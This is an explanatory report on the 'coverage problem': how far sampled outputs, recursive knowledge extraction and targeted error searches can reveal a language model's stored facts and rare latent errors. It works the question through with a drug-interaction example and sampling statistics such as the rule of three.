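# The coverage problem: how much of a language model's knowledge, and how many of its hidden errors, can sampled outputs reveal?

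## What is a latent error, and what does it mean to cover a model's knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and in the process it stores many facts and some mistakes. Developers check a model by reading a sample of its answers, but any sample draws on only a small part of what the model stores. A latent error is a mistaken association in a model, or a faulty use of knowledge, that has not appeared in the outputs examined so far. The coverage problem is the question of how much of a model's knowledge a sample of outputs can reach, and how many latent errors it leaves undetected.

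In an invented example, training has left a model with the false claim that two rare medicines, A and B, are safe to take together. Its developers ask it 100,000 medical questions. Some mention A and some mention B, but none mentions both, and the model answers every question correctly. A model without the error would get the same score. Months later, a pharmacist asks about a patient who takes both medicines, and the model answers that the combination is safe.

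### From weights to answers

Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers and can run to hundreds of billions. The model stores a claim such as "A and B are safe together" as a tendency, spread over many weights, to produce some words rather than others after a given text, not as a written sentence. Given a prompt, the program uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the program always picks the most probable token, at 1 it uses the computed probabilities unchanged, and above 1 it picks unlikely tokens more often.

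Many current models work towards an answer in text, called a reasoning trace, before giving it. The trace can change the answer even to a simple factual question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. The model named the wrong man with reasoning switched off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. A trace can therefore reveal stored knowledge that a direct answer does not, but only knowledge that the question leads the model to recall.

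People outside the company that built a model usually have only black-box access. They can send inputs and read outputs, but they can't see the weights or the internal states, which are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. They can therefore learn about the model only from sampled outputs.

### What one wrong answer leaves open

The single reply the pharmacist received, "yes, safe", could have several explanations. The model may have a false belief, meaning a wrong claim that it asserts consistently when a question calls for it. ("Belief" here describes a pattern in the outputs and implies nothing about experience.) It may have encoded the correct fact but failed to recall it under this wording. Or sampling may have picked an unlikely token, and a second sample would have been correct.

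Repeating a question in the same words exposes random slips. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. Repetition also exposes guesswork. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates on three attempts, although the prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. Answers that vary like this suggest a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a settled claim.

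Many wrong answers stay the same when a model is asked the same question again. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent a model's repeated answers to a question were, and identified the wrong answers that were more consistent than the average correct one. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, these made up 20% of the errors of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 53% of the errors of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. If the larger model were asked again, about half of its wrong answers would therefore look as reliable as correct ones.

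A model that gives the same wrong answer whenever a question is put in the same words may still know the right answer and fail to recall it. For example, a model may correctly state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the failed answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or can't recall it. High certainty in a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing either. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that models reliably answered correctly when asked directly, put them in other prompts of equivalent meaning, and found wrong answers that the models gave with high certainty.

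Hence the need to vary the questions as well as repeat them. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, did this with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took factual questions that the models had got wrong and asked them again in other words, with other instructions and at other temperatures, without adding hints. For 62% of the questions, some variant brought out the correct answer. For 36%, none did, and the model never expressed doubt. Then the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and the 36% shrank to 4%. Most of the stubborn errors, it seems, were guesses that the earlier instructions had pressed into the form of assertions. (Kim and colleagues call the stubborn errors "confabulations". The semantic entropy paper uses the same word for answers that change with the random seed, which is nearly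 the opposite.)

Kim and colleagues recommend about ten rewordings per question, since the labels from ten agree well with the labels from thirty. Ten is reasonable for comparing groups of questions but less reliable for judging a single one. Among the questions that Llama could get right at all, it answered the typical one correctly on only 13% of the rewordings. If rewordings behaved like independent draws, Llama would get all ten wrong on such a question about a quarter of the time. A label of "false belief" is therefore provisional, because however many wrong answers Llama has given, another rewording could still produce a correct one.

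Rewording a question also keeps the same kind of task, and some errors depend on the task. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Other errors come from how the model combines facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes many errors that persist even though the model answers each of the relevant factual questions correctly. In the medicine example, the model might correctly state that A blocks a certain enzyme and that the body needs this enzyme to clear B, and still say that A and B are safe to take together. The definition of a latent error therefore includes faulty use of knowledge.

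### Four conditions for finding an error

Software testers faced a version of this problem decades ago, because a faulty line of code does no visible harm until some input triggers it. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) proposed estimating the probabilities that a section of a program runs, that it affects the program's data, and that the affected data change the output. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt later added that the test must also reveal the failure. *Model-Driven Test Design*, a set of lecture slides from George Mason University, lists all four as necessary conditions for observing a failure and repeats the old warning that testing can show the presence of failures but not their absence.

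The scheme carries over to language models with some changes. For sampling to uncover a given error, four things must happen:

- a prompt calls for the knowledge in question (probability c);
- the model uses the mistaken association in responding (u);
- the output shows it (s);
- a checker, human or automatic, recognises it as wrong (r).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance that one output leads to discovery is simply their product:

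d = c × u × s × r

The value of c depends on the query distribution, the population of inputs that test prompts or real users' prompts come from. The product of the first three factors is the trigger probability, p = c × u × s, which is the chance that one output shows the error, whether or not anyone notices.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the two medicines, that one prompt in a million calls for the combination, the model uses the false claim in half of those cases, the output shows it in four-fifths of these, and the checker catches half of the errors shown. Then p is 4 in 10 million and d is 2 in 10 million, or one discovery in five million outputs on average. If a tester instead writes a prompt that asks about A with B, c becomes 1 and d rises to one in five. It is hard to know which pair to ask about, because a list of 2,000 medicines contains 1,999,000 pairs. None of the developers'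 original 100,000 questions mentions both medicines, so c is zero for those questions, and drawing a thousand answers to each would not have helped.

The other factors can be small too. A model that draws up a dosing schedule may rely on the false claim without stating it, which makes s low. A checker whose reference book omits the interaction has an r of zero, and so does another language model with the same mistake.

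The analogy with software fails when it comes to measuring coverage. A programmer can measure coverage directly by logging which lines of code ran during a test. In the simplest language models, every weight takes part in every answer, so recording which weights were used would not reveal which knowledge the answer drew on.

How much of a model's knowledge questioning can bring out depends on c and u together. The size of p determines how many samples it takes to find a rare error, and what a sample without errors implies about those that remain unseen. Why an error appears in one context but not another depends on u. Re-examining reasoning traces can raise s, since a trace may show steps that the answer alone hides, but r still limits how many errors this finds. Reading internal states might reveal knowledge that the output doesn't show, though someone must still supply an input that calls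 for it. Reading the weights could in principle remove the dependence on c, u and s, but not on r, because someone must still recognise that the claim is wrong.

### Two proposals for repair

How much coverage matters depends on what developers intend to do about latent errors, and there are two main proposals.

One approach is to sample a model's reasoning traces, re-examine them for mistakes and train the model on the corrected result. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, tried a version of this on three models of about seven billion weights each. For each question that a model got wrong, they had it write down a statement that would lead to its wrong answer and one that would lead to the right answer. Further training then made the false statements less probable and the true ones more probable. Other variants get their corrections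 from different sources. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models on worked examples of checking one's own answer, built from TriviaQA questions. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, add corrections to a model's own mistaken reasoning. IBM Research's *Teaching AI models to improve themselves* describes a method in which the model screens its own statements for inaccuracies and contradictions. Self-checking is less circular than it sounds because, according to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), models often fail to take back an answer even when they identify it as wrong in a separate verification question.

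All these methods start from something the model has written. Niwa and colleagues needed a wrong answer to work back from, and the model gives no wrong answer about medicines A and B until somebody asks about the pair. Their results give some reason to hope that corrections spread, since accuracy on unseen questions rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. But those questions came from the same question sets as the training questions, so the results don't show whether a correction would reach a rare and unrelated error.

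The alternative is weight inspection, which means drawing conclusions from the stored weights without waiting for an input to trigger the error. This is appealing because in ordinary programming, a developer who finds a bug can fix it in the source code. With a language model, however, developers do not know which of the billions of weights to change, as Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* explains. This is partly because stored items overlap. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of neural networks, showed with small artificial networks that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference between them. Finding an error would also not automatically fix it. When Slocum and colleagues used a leading method of direct weight editing to implant new claims, it often conveyed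 one aspect of a claim but failed to produce a coherent belief.

### Coverage of what?

In its simplest sense, coverage is the share of a model's stored facts that a sample of its outputs has drawn on at least once. It can also mean the share of the model's errors that appear in the sample, or the share of the query distribution made up of kinds of question already seen. This last sense is called coverage of probability mass. The remainder is the missing mass, the probability that the next question is of a kind not yet seen.

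The three can lie far apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model stores a million facts and has 1,000 of them wrong, and that 10,000 popular facts account for 95% of what users ask. A test that exercises each popular fact once covers 95% of the probability mass and 1% of the facts. If the model has learned popular facts better than obscure ones, the test may meet only two of the errors, or 0.2%. The developers could truthfully report that they had tested nearly everything people ask about, while 998 errors remained. (Some papers use "coverage" for something else again. In Gekhman and colleagues it is the fraction of questions that at least one of several sampled answers gets right, so a model can score well on it while most of its answers are wrong.)

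A search aimed at errors collects them efficiently but tests only a tiny share of the facts. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) worked with a Wikipedia collection of 28.8 million paragraphs. At 25 questions per paragraph, a single pass would take 720 million queries, so they searched selectively. When a model failed, their program looked for paragraphs on similar topics and asked about those next. Across the models tested, 38% of the resulting questions drew wrong answers, compared with 30% for an earlier automatic method. The 38% does not estimate how often users get wrong answers, because the search, unlike users, concentrates on topics where models often fail. The search also favours errors that resemble those already found, and it would probably miss a mistake about two medicines that no paragraph mentions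 together.

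## How much does a model store, and how much can questioning bring out?

The share of a model's knowledge that a test exercises depends on how much the model stores. A trained model comes with no list of the facts it has kept, so researchers have measured storage in small models trained on invented data. They know exactly how much information the data contains, and they work out how much of it the models retain. They measure information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking the right one of 200 equally likely cities takes about 7.6 bits.

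### What fits into the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented populations of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A program described these details in short biographies with varied wording. Because the details were random, a model could not work them out from anything else and had to store them. Each person's details, excluding the name, come to 47.6 bits.

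The researchers trained models of between one million and half a billion weights on the biographies. They then looked at the probabilities that each model gave to the correct names and details, and calculated from these how many bits it must be storing per weight:

R = N × [log₂(M / e^a) + log₂(S / e^b)] / P

Here N is the number of people, M the number of possible names (160 million), S the number of possible combinations of details, and P the number of weights. The model's average losses on names and on details are a and b, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that gives the correct details probability 1 has b = 0 and scores the full log₂ S = 47.6 bits per person for details, while one that gives every combination equal probability scores 0.

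When the training text presented each fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight, and none in the main series exceeded 2.3. With 100 presentations, the figure fell to about 1 bit. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text was clutter about other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. At 100 presentations, the models stored about a twentieth as much from the useful biographies as they did without the clutter. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses at the start of pages could have the same effect in ordinary training text. A drug interaction that only a few web pages mention is probably harder for a model to store, because it appears rarely, amid much clutter and without a marker.

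A model can store a fact without being able to use it. The same two researchers had found earlier that when each person has only one biography in one fixed wording, a model can recite the text but answer almost no questions about it, even after further training on question answering. In this report's terms, the model has encoded the facts but cannot recall them. Those models still stored nearly as many bits per weight as the others, so a capacity figure alone does not show how much of the content questioning could bring out.

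Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure using data with even less structure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, they trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string held exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and there was no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to compress the whole dataset. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

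The two results need not conflict, since one counts facts expressed in sentences and the other counts raw tokens. Both are best read as ceilings on what a model of a given size is likely to hold, because both teams gave their models almost nothing else to learn and repeated the data many times. A commercial model also has to learn grammar, programming and several languages, from text that states most facts only rarely. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, and used more of it than the models could memorise, the models held less about individual passages and began to learn general patterns. These ceilings are not strict mathematical limits, however. Morris and colleagues point out that training may miss the best possible weights, which makes their figure a lower bound on what the design could hold.

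A ceiling on storage also doesn't measure accuracy. A false employer takes up as many bits as a true one, and every "fact" in the biographies was made up anyway. Knowing that a model has room for 14 billion bits therefore doesn't help us estimate how much of what it stores is wrong.

### Inferring size from knowledge

How much a model knows can also give a rough estimate of its size when its maker keeps that secret. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity about facts a model can't deduce, such as the year a particular museum opened. Li put them to 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Based on this trend, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion. At 2 bits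 per weight, a model of that size would have room for more than 600 times as much as a model of 7 billion weights.

Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear monthly gain in factual scores after accounting for model size, although scores on reasoning tests rose quickly over the same period. This supports the idea that facts take up a roughly fixed amount of room in newer and older models alike.

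The scores also show how much black-box questioning can miss. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on was about 1.6 trillion weights, while the estimate for the later Opus 4.8 was 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the later model's tendency to decline to answer, since "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. For a heavily safety-trained model, such an estimate is therefore a lower limit on what the model stores. Reasoning raised scores slightly, by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it, mostly on questions of medium difficulty. The benefit vanished at the most obscure level, as expected if reasoning can only retrieve facts the model already stores.

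Li found that, for institutions and places with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them give its opening date. Between 37% and 47% of answers to questions about years were wrong, compared with under 1% for capital cities. A test that includes a well-known subject may therefore cover only the best-known facts about it and miss errors in the rest.

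### What a million traces would reach

How much of a model's knowledge could a large collection of reasoning traces draw on? Nobody has measured this, but a rough estimate is possible with a few assumptions:

- The model has 7 billion weights and stores 2 bits in each, or 14 billion bits in all.
- Each fact takes 50 bits, so the model stores 280 million facts.
- Each trace draws on 20 distinct facts.

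The figure of 50 bits is deliberately high. A single detail takes about 8 bits in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, and Li puts an exact founding year at about 9. But a real model must also tie each fact to its subject, and many facts have longer answers than a year or a city. The high figure and the assumption of only 7 billion weights both reduce the estimated number of facts to cover, so the traces may cover a smaller share of the model's knowledge than the estimate suggests.

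A million traces then contain 20 million uses of a fact. If no fact ever came up twice, they would reach 20 million out of 280 million, or 7%. But traces return to popular facts again and again. Suppose that popularity follows Zipf's law, a pattern common in language, in which the tenth most popular item comes up a tenth as often as the most popular and the thousandth a thousandth as often. If a fact accounts for a share q of all uses, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Adding up this chance over all 280 million facts gives the expected number of different facts reached:

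| Traces | Uses of a fact | Share of facts reached if none repeats | Share reached under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 million | 7% | 2% |
| 10 million | 200 million | 71% | 13% |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 100% | 58% |

If the use of facts follows Zipf's law, the first million traces use about 6 million different facts, and the other 14 million uses are repeats. Covering 90% of the facts would take roughly 360 million traces. A claim about two rare medicines might well rank around 200 millionth in popularity, and a fact at that rank has about a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in a million traces.

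The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At 8 bits per fact, the model would hold 1.75 billion facts, and a million traces would reach 0.4% of them. If the model fills only a tenth of its capacity, the share rises well above 2%. Zipf's law is also only a guess at how often each fact appears in traces, and a developer who chose unusual questions would get higher coverage than the table shows. Still, several assumptions would have to change a lot at once for a million ordinary traces to come close to full coverage.

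The table also gives only an upper limit on what re-examining these traces could find, because a mistaken claim must still appear in the text and a checker must recognise it.

### Asking the model for everything

A more economical approach is to ask for the facts outright and avoid asking about the same subject twice. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, did this on a large scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They called the result GPTKB, for "GPT knowledge base". The procedure, known as recursive extraction, runs as follows:

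1. Choose a seed entity. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who anticipated the hyperlink.
2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about that entity, as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). The prompt suggests that famous subjects may deserve 50 or more triples and obscure ones only 5 or 10.
3. Have the model pick out the objects that are themselves named entities. MIT is one, while a date is not.
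4. Put every new entity in a queue, ask about each in turn, and repeat.

The seed hardly matters, because general knowledge is densely connected. From Bush the procedure reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten layers. By then it had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about half of them, 101 million triples in all. The run took 27 hours, and the whole project cost $3,500. Afterwards the researchers merged duplicate names for the same relation, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

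Each question yielded about 17 triples, most of them presumably new, compared with six new facts for each imagined trace in the previous estimate. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, but if outside guesses of about 8 billion weights are right, the model would have room for 320 million facts of 50 bits each, and GPTKB would contain about a third of that number. The share of the model's stored facts that GPTKB captured could be higher than a third, because the weights may hold far fewer facts than they have room for. It could also be lower, because some of the triples are guesses that the model produced only because it was prompted for an answer.

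To see how many triples were right, Hu and colleagues had another language model compare a sample of 1,000 with web search results. It judged 31% true, 61% plausible but unconfirmed, 1% implausible and 7% false. If the sample is representative, GPTKB contains around 7 million false statements, more errors than any question-and-answer test has exposed in a model. The search results could neither confirm nor refute the 61% judged plausible, so that group contains an unknown number of further errors that are in the output but have not been identified.

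The checker could not verify 17% of the entities, and some were also invented, including a series of fictional officers whose names differ only in a number at the end. An invented officer is an error in the output, but it probably doesn't reflect anything stored in the weights, since the model may never produce that name again.

Repetition is a problem here too, though a smaller one. When Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, most answers were either short, with around 21 triples, or long, with around 38. The 52 short answers contained 1,116 triples, but only 79 distinct ones. Asking again brought out a few more facts, but the rate of new ones fell steeply.

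### Larger models and cleaner lists

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, in *GPTKB v1.5*. They spent about $14,000 and 18 days extracting 100 million triples, again stopping after ten layers. The automatic check found 75.5% of a sample true and 19.5% false, and a manual check of 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false. The automatic check left only 5% of its triples in the "plausible" group, compared with 61% the first time, so many more received a definite verdict. The larger share of false triples therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 is less reliable than GPT-4o-mini.

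*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the latest version, from August 2026, which contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities extracted from GPT-5.1. The run made 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models over 70 days and cost 6,992 dollars. The main advance over earlier versions is that the program keeps track of which thing a name refers to. When the model mentions "Munich" as a notable work of a French actor, the program compares this with the descriptions already on file, finds that the existing Munich is a city, and creates a new entry for the film. The collection lists 30 members of the eurozone, whereas using names alone it would have listed 365. The real figure is 21.

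Human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples true and 2% false. An automatic check of 1,000 found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. The two false rates imply about 190,000 to 770,000 false triples in total, though each rate rests on only four or five cases. Part of the improvement over earlier versions comes from clearer statements. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper on the collection's website, reports that when the automatic checker was given the triples without descriptions of their subjects, the share judged true fell to 80% and the share judged false rose to 7.7%. The checker had misjudged many correct claims because it was unclear what they were about. Some of the "errors" in the older collections were probably correct claims misjudged for the same reason.

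Even this run left much unexplored. By the time the program had explored half a million entities, about four out of five entity mentions were of ones it already had. Yet more than half of the entities in the finished collection occur only once in it, which suggests that many equally obscure entities never came up. Hu and colleagues also think that many rare facts and entities are missing.

Recursive extraction is also limited because it asks about one subject at a time, and more time would not change that. In the medicine example, it would ask for facts about A and, separately, for facts about B. The false claim about taking them together would appear only if the model happened to include it among the few dozen facts it listed for one or the other. Links between subjects are easily missed this way. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of the 318,000 triples naming a spouse had a matching triple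 stating the marriage from the other side.

### Does the list ever end?

None of the large recursive extraction runs has emptied its queue, so we can't tell from them whether a finished run would give a complete inventory. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) therefore tried the method on three topics small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in the German share index DAX 40. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, at temperature 0 and with identical settings.

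All thirty runs ended by themselves within about three hours. Runs on the same topic produced similar numbers of entities, averaging about 1,670 for Babylon, 274 for the share index and 163 for the television series, but they did not produce the same entities. Giordano and Razniewski compared runs in pairs, dividing the number of names found in both runs by the number found in at least one. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the series and 0.51 for the share index. Two Babylon runs of average size would therefore share about 830 names, and each would have about 840 that the other lacked.

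Some of the disagreement is only in wording, such as "Temple of Marduk" in one run and "Marduk Temple" in another, but much of it is real. Of the 1,060 entities that appeared in one Babylon run but not in a second, only 152 had a close match in meaning in the second. An entity was usually missing because the run never mentioned another entity that would have led to it. Without such a mention, for example, the model was never asked about Tushratta, a king of Mitanni. Two of the ten runs each returned seven facts about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, and the other eight returned none.

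Overlap between runs was lowest for obscure entities. In the Babylon runs, it was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those with no entry in Wikidata, a large public database linked to Wikipedia. A single run is therefore most likely to miss the part of a model's knowledge that most needs checking. An empty queue shows that the procedure has run out of leads, but the model may still hold many facts on the topic. Statistical methods can use the overlap between runs to estimate what every run has missed. Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only the entities that appear in several runs, which makes the result more stable. This makes sense for studying a model's core knowledge, but it is the wrong filter for finding latent errors because it discards rare entities.

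OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B finished the Babylon task in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B were still running after four days, when the researchers stopped them. By then Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples, compared with fewer than 12,000 in a typical GPT-4.1-mini run. Its output had strayed from Babylon to the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947, and included made-up identification numbers in the style of Wikidata. Teuken kept adding the same syllable to the end of a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. Even GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish when the researchers gave it the task in Italian, German or French, because it kept generating slight variations on entities it had already named.

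These failures make "coverage" hard to define for open-ended extraction. A run that never stopped would produce any number of claims, true and false, without coming closer to a complete list of what the weights store. A reader also can't tell a stored false belief from a name invented on the spot without asking the model again.

### Searching where the errors are

A developer who mainly wants to find errors can search for a model's weak spots without first taking an inventory of its knowledge. Song and colleagues took this approach in their search through 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs. They call their method stochastic error ascent because in each round they pick material partly at random and try to move towards regions where the model makes more mistakes.

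The program starts with 40 paragraphs spread over 13 broad subjects. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions from each paragraph and rewords them, giving 25 per paragraph, and the model under test answers them. If the model gets more than half of the questions on a paragraph wrong, the program treats that paragraph as a lead and looks for similar material. It does this by converting texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have related meanings. To save time, it compares the lead with article summaries first, then with the individual paragraphs of the most similar articles. It draws 40 paragraphs at random from the 50 closest matches for each lead to use in the next round.

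The program also records the paragraphs it reached from each lead. If the paragraphs from a lead have an average error rate below one half, it drops that lead and searches elsewhere. After 20 rounds, it has tested 800 paragraphs with 20,000 questions.

Writing the questions cost around 30 dollars per model. Answering them cost from 35 cents for GPT-4o-mini to 48 dollars for DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning traces even for multiple-choice questions. But the 800 paragraphs are only 0.003% of the collection. At the same rate, writing questions for all 28.8 million would cost about a million dollars, which a leading developer could afford but most university groups could not.

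Song and colleagues compared their search with two other methods, AutoBencher and Automated Capability Discovery. AutoBencher also draws on Wikipedia, but it starts from a topic that someone supplies and retrieves related pages to build a difficult test. With 2,000 questions from each method, the search beat AutoBencher by 38% to 30%, and the gap was widest for DeepSeek-V3, at 42% to 26%. Automated Capability Discovery uses no reference text. A language model generates tasks from its own knowledge, and the method records surprising successes and failures. Song and colleagues report that their search found about 40 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery did on the same budget. That ratio overstates the search's advantage, because it counts failed tasks for one method and failed paragraphs for the other. The comparison with AutoBencher is fairer, and shows a real but moderate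 advantage.

Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found every answer correct according to the Wikipedia paragraph it came from. Where Wikipedia is mistaken, though, a model that answers correctly would be marked wrong.

### Do errors keep company?

The search works only if a model that errs on one paragraph is more likely to err on related ones, and to a considerable extent this is true. With the full method, the overall error rate climbed from one round to the next, but it barely rose when Song and colleagues replaced the similarity search with random picks.

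This pattern is to be expected if most of the errors come from gaps in knowledge. A model that has seen little text about a regional art movement will do badly on its painters, exhibitions and dates. Multiple-choice questions strengthen the pattern because the model has to pick an answer even when it has no relevant information. The search is less likely to find an isolated error in a subject the model otherwise handles well. Suppose Wikipedia did have a paragraph on medicines A and B, and the model could correctly answer questions about everything in it except the interaction. The chance that this paragraph is among the first 40 is about 1 in 720,000. Its neighbours would not lead the search there, because the model answers questions about them correctly. If the search reached the paragraph by luck, and one question in 25 was about the interaction, the error rate would be only 4%. The program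 would log the wrong answer but would not treat the paragraph as a lead.

Song and colleagues also trained a small model on the failures they had already found, to predict errors directly. Its predictions were right less than 70% of the time. Errors seem to cluster enough to guide a search, but many follow no pattern that the small model could detect. The search is likely to miss many of those, and finding few errors in later rounds would not show how many it had missed.

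A search based on a reference text cannot find errors about anything outside that text. GPTKB 2.0 gives some idea of how much this excludes. In a sample of its entities, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata, which is far larger than Wikipedia. Web searches confirmed that 90.5% of these missing entities are real. So GPT-5.1 makes claims about many subjects that a Wikipedia-based search would miss. The search could take its subjects from GPTKB instead, but not its answers, because those come from a language model. Someone would have to establish the correct answers separately, and they are hardest to find for obscure subjects.

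## How many samples does it take to meet one rare error?

Other outputs give no clues to an isolated error, so developers who don't already suspect it can only keep sampling until an output shows it. The number of samples this takes depends on the trigger probability p, the chance that a given output shows the error.

A single output leaves the error hidden with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, n of them all leave it hidden with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one sighting is the remainder:

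1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each output independently has probability p of containing the error, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−np) for small p. The average wait is 1/p outputs, but after that many there is still about a 37% chance that the error has not appeared. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3/p outputs, because (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

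| Trigger probability p | Outputs for a 50% chance of a sighting | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 700,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 4 in 10 million (the medicine example) | 1.7 million | 7.5 million | 11.5 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 700 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

A million traces would have a 33% chance of showing the false claim about medicines A and B at least once. The checker in that example catches half of the errors shown, so the chance of catching the claim is 18%. If people used the model a billion times a day, the claim would appear about 400 times daily.

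### What a clean sample rules out

Developers don't usually know p, the probability that an output contains the error, but they can estimate an upper bound on it after checking n outputs and finding no errors. If p were larger than about 3/n, they would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't help here because it gives a margin of zero when no errors have been found. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the rule as very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event in their own patients.

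A million clean traces are therefore consistent with a p of up to 3 in a million. At a billion uses a day, that is up to 3,000 occurrences daily. Lowering the bound to one occurrence a day would take 3 billion clean traces. At any scale, developers have to check three days' worth of use without finding the error to rule out more than one occurrence a day.

The bound is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it, and p may well be zero. A million clean traces are expected if the model doesn't have the error, but they are also 90% likely if it does and p is 1 in 10 million.

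A sample counts as clean if the checker finds no errors in it, so the bound strictly applies to the chance of discovery, d. If the checker recognises half of the errors it sees, p could be as high as 6 in a million, or 6,000 occurrences a day. If it recognises none, a clean sample sets no limit on p. The bound also covers only one error, or one defined class of errors, at a time; a model with many different errors requires other statistics.

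### The limits of testing aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked through the arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose a flight computer must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about ten billion hours. A single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years to appear if engineers tested one computer, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 at once.

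Language-model developers are better placed in some ways, because they can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for real users to send prompts. Butler and Finelli also considered systems that can be tested without waiting for real inputs. A system that receives one input a day in use, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the same standard in 1.3 years of testing. But they pointed out that someone must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it, and certainly does for a claim about a rare drug interaction.

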